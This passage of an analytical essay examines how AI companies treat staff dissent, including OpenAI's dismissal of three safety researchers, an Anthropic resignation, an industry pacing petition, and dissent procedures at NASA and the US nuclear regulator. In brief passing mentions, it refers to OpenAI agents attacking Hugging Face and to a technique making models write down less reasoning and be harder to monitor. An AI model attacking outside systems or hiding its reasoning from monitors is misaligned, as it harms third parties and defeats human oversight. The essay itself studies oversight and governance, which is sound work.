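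OpenAI had good reason to tighten its rules and not let each employee decide which secrets were safe to discuss. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports that some staff had complained to top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT came out in 2022. They thought outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain the company's technology fairly easily, because anyone with access to its code could see the details of many projects. In August 2026 a senior executive moved a quarter of the production engineers to work on security. On 13 October federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, whom prosecutors charged with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

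People worried about safety should also have wanted to protect the secret in The Information's article. If a technique makes a model more capable and harder to monitor, publishing its details helps rivals copy it. The three researchers made this point in their defence, writing that the article had undermined their attempt to get companies to agree on limits. Anthropic took a similar position when it offered METR "employee-like access" in October, telling staff not to share information about "model architectures" because of the high risk of leaks.

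But outside evaluators need to know that a new model writes down less of its reasoning than the last one. They can often learn this without being told how the developers achieved it, and a company could write a rule that lets staff share the fact but not the method. Balesni says he separated the two when he removed company secrets from his proposal. Outsiders can't easily judge whether he removed all of them, since they would need to see both versions and know what OpenAI considers secret.

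Disappearing messages cause a similar difficulty. They protect confidential information if someone steals a phone, but they also destroy the record that could show an employee leaked nothing. An investigator who discovers that an employee used them learns very little about whether the employee leaked anything, but may well become more suspicious.

### Why an unexplained dismissal silences other people

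Even if the three researchers did something any company would dismiss people for, their former colleagues don't know what it was. They know that the three talked to METR, used Signal, circulated proposals about model design and posted their fears online. If OpenAI had named the offence, the remaining staff could avoid it and carry on with everything else. Because it didn't, a cautious person may stop doing all of these things.

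Even a small risk of dismissal can deter a researcher from speaking frankly. If she earns $400,000 a year and thinks that a frank conversation with METR carries a 1% chance of dismissal, her expected loss is $4,000 of a year's salary, not counting her shares, while most of the benefit goes to other people. She may decide against the conversation even if she fully believes OpenAI's statement. A written rule that clearly allowed it would remove most of that risk.

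Vague rules most affect employees who want to obey them, because those employees will avoid conversations that might look bad later. They have the least effect on the people they are meant to stop, since someone who has decided to sell a secret already knows he is breaking the rules. According to Korbak and colleagues, OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, so even a careful employee could not have looked up the answer to every question. They wrote that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, everyone is "left guessing where the line is".

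Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to outside groups and to raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he has an interest in giving it, but it fits the 2003 interviews, in which a colleague's bad experience could be enough to keep someone quiet. When Mowshowitz wrote about the case, he noted that nobody at OpenAI had commented. They may have been afraid, or they may not have known what had happened. Former employees spoke more freely, and one of them, Pamela Mishkin, warned staff at every AI developer that they could be dismissed at any moment.

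### Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024

OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had also spent time on that team. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that the dismissals followed an internal investigation and that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had reportedly played a key role in the attempt to remove Altman five months earlier. Transformer noted that Aschenbrenner was also among the few employees who appear not to have signed the letter demanding Altman's return.

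Aschenbrenner says the leak was a pretext and that OpenAI dismissed him for taking concerns about its security to the board. Mowshowitz finds this credible. Later reports that other employees had given the board similar warnings support Aschenbrenner's concerns, but they are not evidence of why OpenAI dismissed him.

What OpenAI told the people it dismissed differed between cases. Aschenbrenner says the company told him explicitly which action it fired him for, and Mowshowitz thinks this made the company look worse. If so, OpenAI may have concluded that saying less is safer. Saying less protects the company from an argument over whether the offence was serious enough, but it leaves the remaining staff with no idea what to avoid.

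Aschenbrenner thought OpenAI did too little to protect its secrets, whereas the researchers dismissed in 2026 wanted it to be more open with outside evaluators. It is suspicious that the company accused critics of both kinds of mishandling information. But safety researchers see a lot of sensitive material and often know people at other organisations, so they would probably face more such accusations than most staff even at a company that treated everyone fairly. Two sets of dismissals are too few to tell these explanations apart.

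### Events after 9 October

On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman about the dismissals. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they asked him to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was grounds for dismissal. Another question was whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns or talking to safety groups. They set a deadline of 13 November, but a letter from individual members of Congress does not oblige a company to answer.

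The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two other employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If the report is accurate, their response was a clearer failure than the dismissals, because nobody disputes the two employees' conduct and events soon proved them right.

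On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the attack. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI said the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI developer has found (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The state is not suing on behalf of the three researchers, who are not known to have brought their own case, but its lawyers may be able to obtain internal records of how managers treated staff warnings.

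The three researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. Instead, on the day California sued, OpenAI announced that METR and three other organisations would assess its work from inside the company. The arrangement partly provides the clear rules the researchers had asked for, since OpenAI approves certain employees in advance to speak to the assessors. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else contacts the team from Apollo Research, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance. But an employee who is afraid of her managers cannot use this channel without them finding out.

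## Case reports: employees who challenged the leadership and stayed

Many employees of AI companies have publicly criticised their employer and stayed. Their cases are better evidence than resignations of how much open disagreement a company will tolerate. They may also show whether a company ever changes course in response, but only if the employees really were contradicting their leaders. That is less clear than the headlines suggest.

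### Anthropic in September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly, and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. He said people at Anthropic understood the danger but believed they had to build it first because nobody else would act responsibly. He thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger* quotes his closing appeal to other researchers to "call for different conditions".

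ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) described Coxon as a former safety researcher, but by his own account he worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and acquires most of its abilities. His job was to help build the systems, not to find their dangers. He told Axios that he had spent four months at Anthropic and left two months before any of his shares vested, but TechSpot (2026) dates his move to July, which would make his stay ten weeks at most. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. His warning was therefore a judgement about the company's strategy, not a report of a hidden test result, and his colleagues could judge that strategy at least as well as he could.

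Several of them responded within hours. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and that staff did believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance of this happening within a decade above 10%, though he considered the risk from present models low. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were generally more worried, that companies carried on partly for commercial reasons, and that many staff "desperately want to slow down". Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Joe Benton, a third safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

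Hubinger and Marks endorsed only part of what Coxon had said. Both confirmed that people at Anthropic fear the technology, but neither repeated the charge that the company was acting irresponsibly, and neither called for a ban. Marks said he worked there because he hoped his research would make extinction less likely.

They also did not contradict their chief executive about the danger, since Amodei had already put the chance of AI going very badly at 25%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing before Anthropic's stock market listing. The post came closest to dissent when he admitted that the company had no plan. That admission is hard to reconcile with the marketing explanation, because few companies would want investors to read it.

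### What Anthropic said and did

Anthropic told City AM that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks (*Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). It said it favoured a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to pace the release of powerful models. Nothing public suggests that the company punished Hubinger, Marks or Benton.

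Amodei went further in a CNN interview that weekend, saying he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans* reports. He also said Coxon had called Anthropic the most responsible company and was criticising the industry as a whole. Coxon may have said something like this elsewhere, and he did write that Anthropic understood the stakes better than OpenAI. But in his first post he wrote "Neither company is acting responsibly", so Amodei was agreeing with a milder criticism than the one Coxon had published.

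Four days after the resignation, Amodei published an essay on slowing the development of frontier AI. Mint's *'World has to work together...'* summarises its three proposals: putting outside evaluators inside the companies, having companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) argues that Amodei accepted Coxon's diagnosis but rejected his remedy, since the essay says that pacing does not mean halting training. Amodei also told CNN that if the industry went too slowly, the wrong people would end up in charge of AI, which is much the same argument Coxon had resigned over.

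Amodei had other reasons to write the essay, so its timing does not show that Coxon prompted it. He had signed a petition on the same subject in July, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that month. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Anthropic had also said, before Coxon resigned, that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

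Coxon clearly brought the warning to more people. His post passed 100 million views within days, while Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI had drawn about 6 million and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic about 1 million. paddo attributes the difference to the colleagues who confirmed what Coxon wrote. Lichtenberg gives more weight to the public's growing hostility to data centres, and points out that repetition can make a claim seem plausible whether or not it is true. The number of views is therefore not evidence that Coxon was right.

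For employees, the replies may have mattered more than the audience. Most of the silent employees in the 2003 interviews thought their colleagues shared their concern but could not be sure, and a public post by a team leader removes that doubt. In Asch's experiments, a single partner was enough for most people to stop going along with the majority. However, Hubinger and Marks both lead teams, so a newly hired evaluator who saw them keep their jobs would learn little about what would happen to her if she wrote the same thing, and less about what would happen if she wrote that Anthropic should stop.

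### A petition that the executives signed

The July petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, is the largest collective statement by AI company employees about the risks of their work. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated development here means AI systems doing AI research, which the signatories feared could advance faster than anyone's ability to control the results. They argued that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone.

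It had 1,134 signatories on 28 July, the day it appeared, according to a copy of the public list made by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. These four companies employed nearly all of them:

| Company | Signatories on 28 July | Senior signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | Dario Amodei, chief executive, and several other co-founders |
| OpenAI | 330 | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer |
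| Google | 191 | Anca Dragan, head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind |
| Meta | 62 | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist |

The total later reached 1,324, according to the count Willison quotes. Anthropic had more than 2,500 employees in 2026, so its 533 signatories were at most about a fifth of its staff.

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the petition. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. So employees of either company who signed were agreeing with their leaders, at least officially. This makes the petition poor evidence that those leaders tolerate dissent.

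The petition was easy for the companies to endorse because it didn't require them to do anything. Suppose two companies would each prefer that both slow down, but would rather race than slow down alone. Both can sincerely sign a request for somebody to make them slow down together, and will keep racing until somebody does. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August, a month after the petition appeared, it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). This was consistent with the petition, so an employee who thought that OpenAI should have waited regardless of its rivals would have needed a different petition.

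The petition did ask the government to act. In early September, however, the Trump administration was resisting attempts to rein in AI and had just persuaded the Group of 20 countries to back guidelines for lighter regulation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

Some signatories may still have felt they were taking a risk. On the first day, 267 people, almost a quarter of the total, withheld their names. They may have worked for companies that had not endorsed the petition, or wanted to avoid attention from strangers. But if many worked at Anthropic or OpenAI and were hiding their names from their managers, their company's endorsement had not convinced them that signing was safe. The published totals do not show which explanation is right.

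### OpenAI and regulation

Some OpenAI researchers openly criticised a pro-AI political group to which Greg Brockman, the company's president, had planned to give another $25 million. Curi reports that he dropped the plan. OpenAI also backed an Illinois bill on transparency and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. Staff claim some credit for this turn towards regulation.

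People close to the companies gave Curi another explanation, saying that safety incidents and a political backlash had made some regulation look inevitable, so executives decided to influence the rules instead of fighting them. OpenAI attributed the change to what it was seeing in its own technology.

Everyone who offered an explanation had a reason to favor it. Researchers like to think they have influence, and a company does not want lawmakers to believe its staff dictate its policy. A source close to the Trump administration, who complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, may have wanted someone to blame for losing an ally against regulation. The explanations are also compatible, because the Hugging Face attack both strengthened the researchers' argument and frightened the executives.

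A comparison between companies would help separate the effect of staff objections from that of the public backlash. If an AI company with few outspoken researchers faced the same backlash and came to support regulation just as quickly, OpenAI's staff probably made little difference. Until someone makes that comparison, the cancelled donation is the best evidence for the researchers' account, because they had objected to that particular payment. But the donation had begun to attract bad publicity, so Brockman might have thought it poor value anyway.

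None of these changes delayed a model. A company gives up much less by supporting an audit bill than by holding back a product for three months, and staff who can get it to support a bill may not be able to get it to delay a product. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers that October suggests that its tolerance of dissent has limits, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

### Google and Project Maven

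The best-known success of staff protest at an AI company concerned Project Maven, a US Defense Department project that used AI to identify objects in drone video. Google began helping with it in 2017. When Google's staff found out, about 4,000 signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to cancel the work and promise that the company would never build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year, and within days it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

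This case is much stronger evidence of influence than the 2026 petition. The employees opposed something their leaders had chosen to do, asked for a specific decision and mostly got it. Most of them kept their jobs. They were a small minority in a company of tens of thousands, and few of them could have been irreplaceable scientists.

They got less than they had asked for, though, and some of what they won did not last. Google went on doing other work for the military, and in 2025 it removed the promise about weapons from its principles. In 2026 Google DeepMind signed the Pentagon deal that Alex Turner left over. A company that gives way to a protest can reverse its decision later, when the organisers may have left and new staff may not object. Curi reports that researchers at Anthropic also complicated the company's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon in 2026.

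### The letter that brought back Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days more than 700 employees, nearly the whole staff, had signed a letter demanding his return and threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted as a director to dismiss Altman, also signed. Altman was back within five days, and only one of the directors who had removed him kept a seat on the board.

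The employees had a reasonable complaint, since the board had told them almost nothing about why it had acted. They also had money at stake, because a planned sale of employees' shares, valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion, was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed. Loyalty to a leader, anger at a secretive board and self-interest all contributed to the letter, and a signature doesn't show which of these moved a particular person.

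As more colleagues signed, refusing to sign became harder. An employee who agreed with the board would have been in much the same position as Asch's subjects, except that her employer could find out who had not signed.

Staff overruled the only body with authority to dismiss the chief executive by threatening to deprive the company of the people it needs to build its models. The same threat might let them force a reluctant chief executive to delay a dangerous model. Whether this power makes AI safer depends on what staff want. At a company that hires for devotion to its mission, pays in shares and grows quickly, they will probably side with the leaders more often than they oppose them.

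### Why some researchers can afford to object

Brookings' *Researchers United*, a commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, attributes AI researchers' influence to supply and demand. An accomplished AI technologist once told him that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number has grown, but training takes years, so a company that loses such people cannot quickly replace them. Standout researchers were earning $5 million or more a year when he wrote, and the most sought-after have since received far more. According to Curi, some also have favourable vesting schedules, which make leaving less costly.

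A rough calculation shows how far this power might reach. Suppose that refusing a researcher's request raises the chance that she will leave by p, and that losing her would cost the company L. It has a financial reason to agree if the cost of agreeing, C, satisfies

C < pL.

With invented figures of L = $500 million for a star researcher and p = 10%, the company should be willing to give up something worth up to $50 million to keep her. That could cover a change in its political donations, but not a launch delay that would cost $1 billion, unless at least 20 such researchers demanded it. For an ethics reviewer who could be replaced for $1 million, the same 10% would justify a concession worth at most $100,000.

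The calculation leaves out publicity, which explains most of Coxon's influence. He was young and had barely started at Anthropic, so the company probably lost little research when he left. The calculation also assumes that executives care only about money, when some of them may agree with the researcher and welcome an excuse to do what she asks.

The commentary acknowledges that this power has limits, and that when someone resigns in frustration, a person with similar ideas often takes the job.

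### Ethics and policy staff

Nobody appears to have measured how much bargaining power ethics and policy staff have, but the cases suggest that it is much less. The Google employees who protested over Timnit Gebru's departure obtained an apology, but she did not return. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity* notes that Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 a few hours before Sutskever and Leike. Two years later, Lichtenberg's list of the industry's notable exits over safety included both men but not her. One list is weak evidence, but if few people remember a resignation like hers, threatening to resign gives such staff little leverage.

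These employees also have less leverage when they threaten to leave, because their departure may not slow the company down. Losing a pretraining researcher may delay the next model, but losing an ethics reviewer may well speed up the next launch, because one fewer person can raise objections. Her resignation hurts the company only if it needs her approval, or if customers, regulators or her colleagues care that she has gone. Safety evaluators are somewhere in between. The best of them are also skilled machine learning researchers whom a rival would hire, as Anthropic hired Leike, but the company can still train models without them.

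Staff with little power may be able to get support from researchers who have more, but only on concerns that both groups share. The researchers who signed the 2026 petition were worried about AI systems that automate AI research, and they might not risk anything over a biased hiring tool or a reviewer's complaint about surveillance. The Brookings commentary suggests more permanent arrangements, such as a staff representative on the board or a works council, an elected body that management has to consult. It also urges researchers to resist any tendency to hire only "true believers", who will criticise less. An elected representative could speak for people whom the company could easily replace, though the events of November 2023 suggest that OpenAI's staff might not have elected a critic of Altman.

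Even the most sought-after researchers may lose their bargaining power. According to the July petition, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If they are right, they will soon need fewer of the scarce researchers they now worry about losing, and L in the calculation above will fall. Researchers would then lose their influence just as the development they most fear begins. Those who want a lasting right to object would do better to get it in writing while they are still hard to replace.

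## The record of formal dissent procedures in spaceflight, nuclear regulation and finance

Staff in some other hazardous fields already have a written right to object. An engineer at NASA can take a disagreement as far as the head of the agency. NASA adopted this procedure only after two accidents in which engineers who fully believed in the space shuttle could not get a warning through. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had a procedure for dissenting staff for decades. David Robinson wanted OpenAI to hire people from fields like these.

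### Challenger, 1986

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, learned that the temperature at the launch site might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. Rubber rings in the booster joints held in hot gas. Cold hardens rubber, so the rings would take longer to seal. Gas had leaked past them before, and the worst leak had been on the coldest flight, at 53°F. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, had written in an earlier memo, which the Online Ethics Center reproduces, of his "very real fear" that NASA would lose a flight.

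Thiokol's managers backed the engineers at first. In a teleconference that evening, Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F. The report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident describes how the company came to reverse that recommendation. George Hardy, a NASA engineering manager, said he was appalled by it but would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, and that the shuttle might have to wait until April to meet it.

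Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went through the evidence again with photographs and a sketch, and stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed, without polling the engineers, to recommend a launch. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The next morning, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

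The managers could point out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, so cold could not be the only cause, and that Boisjoly had no data to quantify his concern when NASA asked him to. But Lund later testified that the meeting had reversed the usual burden of proof. Instead of having to show that its boosters were ready, Thiokol felt it had to prove that they would fail, which it could not do.

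A simple calculation shows how much difference this makes. Delay is worth its cost, D, if the extra probability of disaster, p, and the loss from a disaster, L, satisfy

pL > D.

Suppose that waiting a day would have cost $1 million and losing a shuttle $3 billion, not counting the crew's lives. NASA should then have waited if the cold raised the risk of losing the shuttle by more than 1 in 3,000. Boisjoly could not prove that the seals would fail, but Mulloy's evidence, which included two tests of a ring at 30°F, could not show that the added risk was below 1 in 3,000. An evaluator at an AI company will usually lose the argument if she has to prove that a new model will cause harm, but she will often win if the product team has to prove that it won't.

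The objection also never reached the people who could have stopped the launch. NASA had four levels of review, and at each one managers certified in writing that their part of the shuttle was ready. Mulloy and his boss, Stanley Reinartz, considered the seals a matter for their own level. Late that night they telephoned the manager of the whole shuttle programme to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the engineers' objection. Four senior officials told the commission that they had known nothing about it, and one of them, the launch director, said he would not have launched if he had known.

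After seal damage on a flight in 1985, NASA formally restricted further launches, but the review procedure allowed Mulloy to waive the restriction, and he did so for six flights in a row. The officials above him knew of neither the restriction nor the waivers.

Boisjoly testified that he had been able to give his view, and that managers were entitled to hear an engineer's advice and decide against it. His testimony does not suggest that he doubted the shuttle programme, and he had been willing to keep flying in warmer weather. The commission concluded that Thiokol had reversed its position to accommodate a major customer. A company in that situation can overrule its engineers without suspecting them of disloyalty.

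### Columbia, 2003

Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank 82 seconds after lift-off and hit the left wing at about 500 miles an hour. Engineers noticed it on film the next day. None of the cameras showed what the foam had done to the wing, so the engineers wanted the military to photograph the shuttle in orbit.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes three requests for images of the shuttle in orbit. The chairman of the group that studied launch film asked a shuttle manager at the Kennedy Space Center. A manager at a contractor telephoned another shuttle manager on behalf of employees assessing the damage. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead that assessment, emailed his superiors in the engineering department to ask whether they could "petition (beg)" for outside help.

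The first two requests led managers to contact the Defense Department, which began to prepare. Linda Ham, chair of the mission management team, then asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures. They said no, and NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham did not ask the engineers who were assessing the damage. When they heard of the cancellation, they assumed she had considered and refused their request, but she had mainly been reacting to the other two.

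A manager had told the engineers assessing the damage to Columbia that NASA would seek pictures only if the need was "mandatory". When investigators later asked what that meant, most of the team could only shrug. The team needed pictures to assess the damage, but had to show that the damage was bad to get them. Rocha wrote an email calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible" and quoting NASA's safety posters, which told staff to say so if something was not safe. He printed it and showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to jump the chain of command. The team considered including a slide about the pictures in its presentation to managers but dropped the idea. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, and its crew of seven died.

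The engineers' own analysis also contributed to the misjudgment. A computer model had predicted that the foam could penetrate the wing's protection, but the engineers discounted the result because they believed the model usually exaggerated damage. They reported to Ham's team that the foam had not endangered the flight. The managers wanted reassurance, and some of it came from engineers who privately still wanted the pictures. The investigators faulted the managers for not asking how uncertain the analysis was.

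Some of the engineers told the board they had feared ridicule from colleagues and managers if they pressed their concerns. Employees in the 2003 interviews on silence at work described a similar fear of seeming to be troublemakers. The schedule made it even harder to speak up. NASA headquarters was determined to launch a part of the International Space Station on 19 February 2004 and had sent employees a screensaver that counted down to the date. The board thought that NASA's can-do attitude also made it hard for staff to admit that something could not or should not be done.

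NASA also had safety staff, but they did little beyond attending the meetings and accepting the analysis. Bryan O'Connor, the agency's highest-ranking safety official, left the question of pictures to the shuttle's managers when a colleague raised it with him. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation, very different from the one the Challenger commission had criticised, but found a weakened one. Rocha later wrote a training study of the accident for NASA, *Accident Case Study of Organizational Silence & Communication Breakdown* (2011).

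The accounts of both accidents come from investigations of disasters, which have the same bias as resignation letters. Hardy testified that the argument over Challenger's seals was much like the arguments before many earlier flights. If engineers had objected to 50 of those flights and all 50 had landed safely, a manager would have had some reason to discount the next objection, and no commission would have investigated the earlier ones. The reports show in detail how a warning can get lost, but not how often NASA's engineers were right.

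### NASA's technical authority

The Columbia board recommended that NASA take control of technical requirements, and all waivers of them, away from the managers responsible for schedules and costs and give it to a separate engineering authority funded directly by headquarters. Mulloy could not have waived his own launch restriction under such a system.

*Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023), a seminar for staff at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, describes how the agency acted on this advice. NASA first gave individual engineers warrants to act as independent authorities, following the model of the US Navy's submarine safety programme. It later adopted a system in which project managers, engineers and safety staff balance one another. Engineering and safety each have their own funding and chain of command. NASA also applied the system to all its programmes,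 not only the shuttle, and now has a medical authority too.

Technical authority at NASA starts with the administrator, who heads the agency. For engineering, it passes to the chief engineer, then to the director of each centre, and down through several layers to the lead engineer on a project. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, nobody has this authority without a formal delegation that goes back to the administrator, and a project does not pay the people who hold it. So a project manager who dislikes an engineer's answer cannot cut the engineer's budget, though the two still have to work together.

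Formal dissent is the procedure for an engineer who loses an argument and thinks the decision is seriously wrong. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, a set of training slides, gives three conditions. She must have a sound reason, must think the matter important enough for senior managers to review, and must specifically ask for the procedure. If she would have done it differently but can live with the decision, she doesn't qualify. The steps are as follows:

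1. She raises the problem with the project or with the technical authority, who tries to settle it at the lowest possible level.
2. If she still disagrees once there is a decision, she tells the technical authority for engineering, safety or health that she wants to dissent formally.
3. The two sides agree on a written account of what they disagree about, and each describes the risks of the decision as it sees them.
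4. A manager at that level decides.
5. If she is not satisfied she can go up a level, and then another, until she reaches the administrator.

At NASA, the technical authority must guide a dissenter through the process, treat her fairly, ensure that the right data reach the decision-maker, and record the result. NASA forbids retribution. Under its rules, a dissenter must believe that the decision needs to change "for the good of NASA", which the National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018) explains can mean the good of the agency, a mission, a single project or safety.

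NASA's dissent procedure would have helped Boisjoly more than Rocha. The Thiokol engineers had a recommendation, charts and a clear opponent, but no way past Reinartz. They worked for a contractor, but the procedure is open to organisations as well as individuals. Rocha had too little evidence and needed permission to collect more. NASA calls its procedure "data-driven" and expects a dissenter to arrive with a well-supported argument, so it might not help an engineer who has been refused permission to gather evidence. An AI evaluator who wants another month to test a model is in Rocha's position.

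O'Connor's later conduct is some evidence that NASA changed. In 2006, he and the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because of doubts about foam. The administrator, Michael Griffin, listened to them and decided to launch anyway. They didn't fight the decision, because the crew could have sheltered in the space station if foam had damaged the shuttle. The flight returned safely. O'Connor had been less direct in 2003, when he deferred to the shuttle's managers without pressing the question, but anyone in his job would have been bolder three years after Columbia, with or without a new procedure.

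There is little evidence of how often the procedure works. The training slides mention numerous cases in which dissent led to improvements, but training slides would be expected to present the procedure favorably. Hyde and colleagues warn staff about "churn", their word for disagreements that drag on and distract a project. In their experience, this most often happens because somebody strongly disagrees with a decision but never files a formal dissent. They blame this partly on the people who won't file, but staff may equally find the procedure too daunting or not expect to win.

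A 2018 review also suggests that the system needed attention. NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018) records a decision to keep independent funding and improve the dissent process. NASA's *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan Decision Memo* (2018) then called for a search for gaps in that funding, and for telling staff how to escalate a dissent. The agency apparently thought that some staff still did not know how to do this fifteen years after Columbia.

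The dissent procedure did not prevent trouble with Starliner, a Boeing spacecraft that developed faults while taking two astronauts to the space station in 2024. In February 2026 NASA published a 311-page investigation, and its administrator, Jared Isaacman, called decision-making and leadership the most troubling failure (Scientific American's report of his press conference). NASA did not at first class the flight as a serious mishap, which Isaacman attributed to internal pressure to keep Boeing involved and flights on schedule (ClickOrlando, *NASA boss blasts Boeing, agency managers for Starliner's botched astronaut flight*, 2026). Michael Roberto, who studied the Columbia accident with Amy Edmondson, saw many of the same problems in the Starliner case (Roberto, *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, 2026).

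### Differing professional opinions at the nuclear regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects American nuclear power stations. Its staff can object in two main ways. An employee who has worked on a document and disagrees with it can withhold her signature and attach her reasons. An employee who disagrees with an established position or decision can file a differing professional opinion.

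A dissenting employee is expected to discuss the matter with her managers first. She then submits a written statement of the position she disputes, her own view, and what might happen if the agency ignores her view. If the statement meets the requirements, a senior manager appoints a panel, usually of three people who have not worked on the question, including one from a list she proposes. The panel interviews her, studies the evidence and writes a report, and then the senior manager decides. She can appeal to the agency's top career official. At the end, she can ask the commission to publish the file.

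At the nuclear regulator, a panel of colleagues with no stake in the original decision first examines the dissenter's case, and she has some say in who sits on it. Management still makes the final decision. NASA has nothing quite like this panel. A dissenter there argues her case before one manager after another, and each may have the same interest in the launch.

The best-known case concerns Diablo Canyon, a power station on the California coast. Michael Peck, formerly the commission's senior inspector there, filed an opinion in 2013 about a fault that geologists had found near the plant. He argued that an earthquake on the fault could shake the reactors harder than their licence allowed, and he wanted them shut down until the owner showed that the equipment would survive. The panel and the senior manager disagreed with him, and he lost his appeal in September 2014. The commission then published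 the documents, so anyone could compare his reasoning with the panel's.

Unlike Kokotajlo at OpenAI, Peck got a detailed answer, though he waited more than a year for it while the reactors kept running. That delay may be tolerable for a plant that operates for decades, but an AI company may release and replace several models in the same time.

The commission has nearly 3,000 employees but usually receives only a handful of these opinions a year. Staff may be settling most disagreements informally, as the rules ask them to, or they may be afraid to file. There is some evidence of fear. In the commission's own reviews, including a 2018 study of reprisal and the chilling effect, some employees said they believed that raising a differing view had harmed them or would do so. People who have used the procedure have complained of lower performance ratings and of exclusion from work. Such unofficial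 penalties are hard to prove in any workplace, and too few people file for anyone to calculate a reliable rate of retaliation.

### Banks with powerful risk managers

A bank's risk managers have a job much like that of an AI company's safety staff. They tell the traders and lenders who earn the bank's profits when a bet is too dangerous. Some banks give risk managers far more power than others, and the results of their work are easier to measure than an AI safety team's because banks publish their losses.

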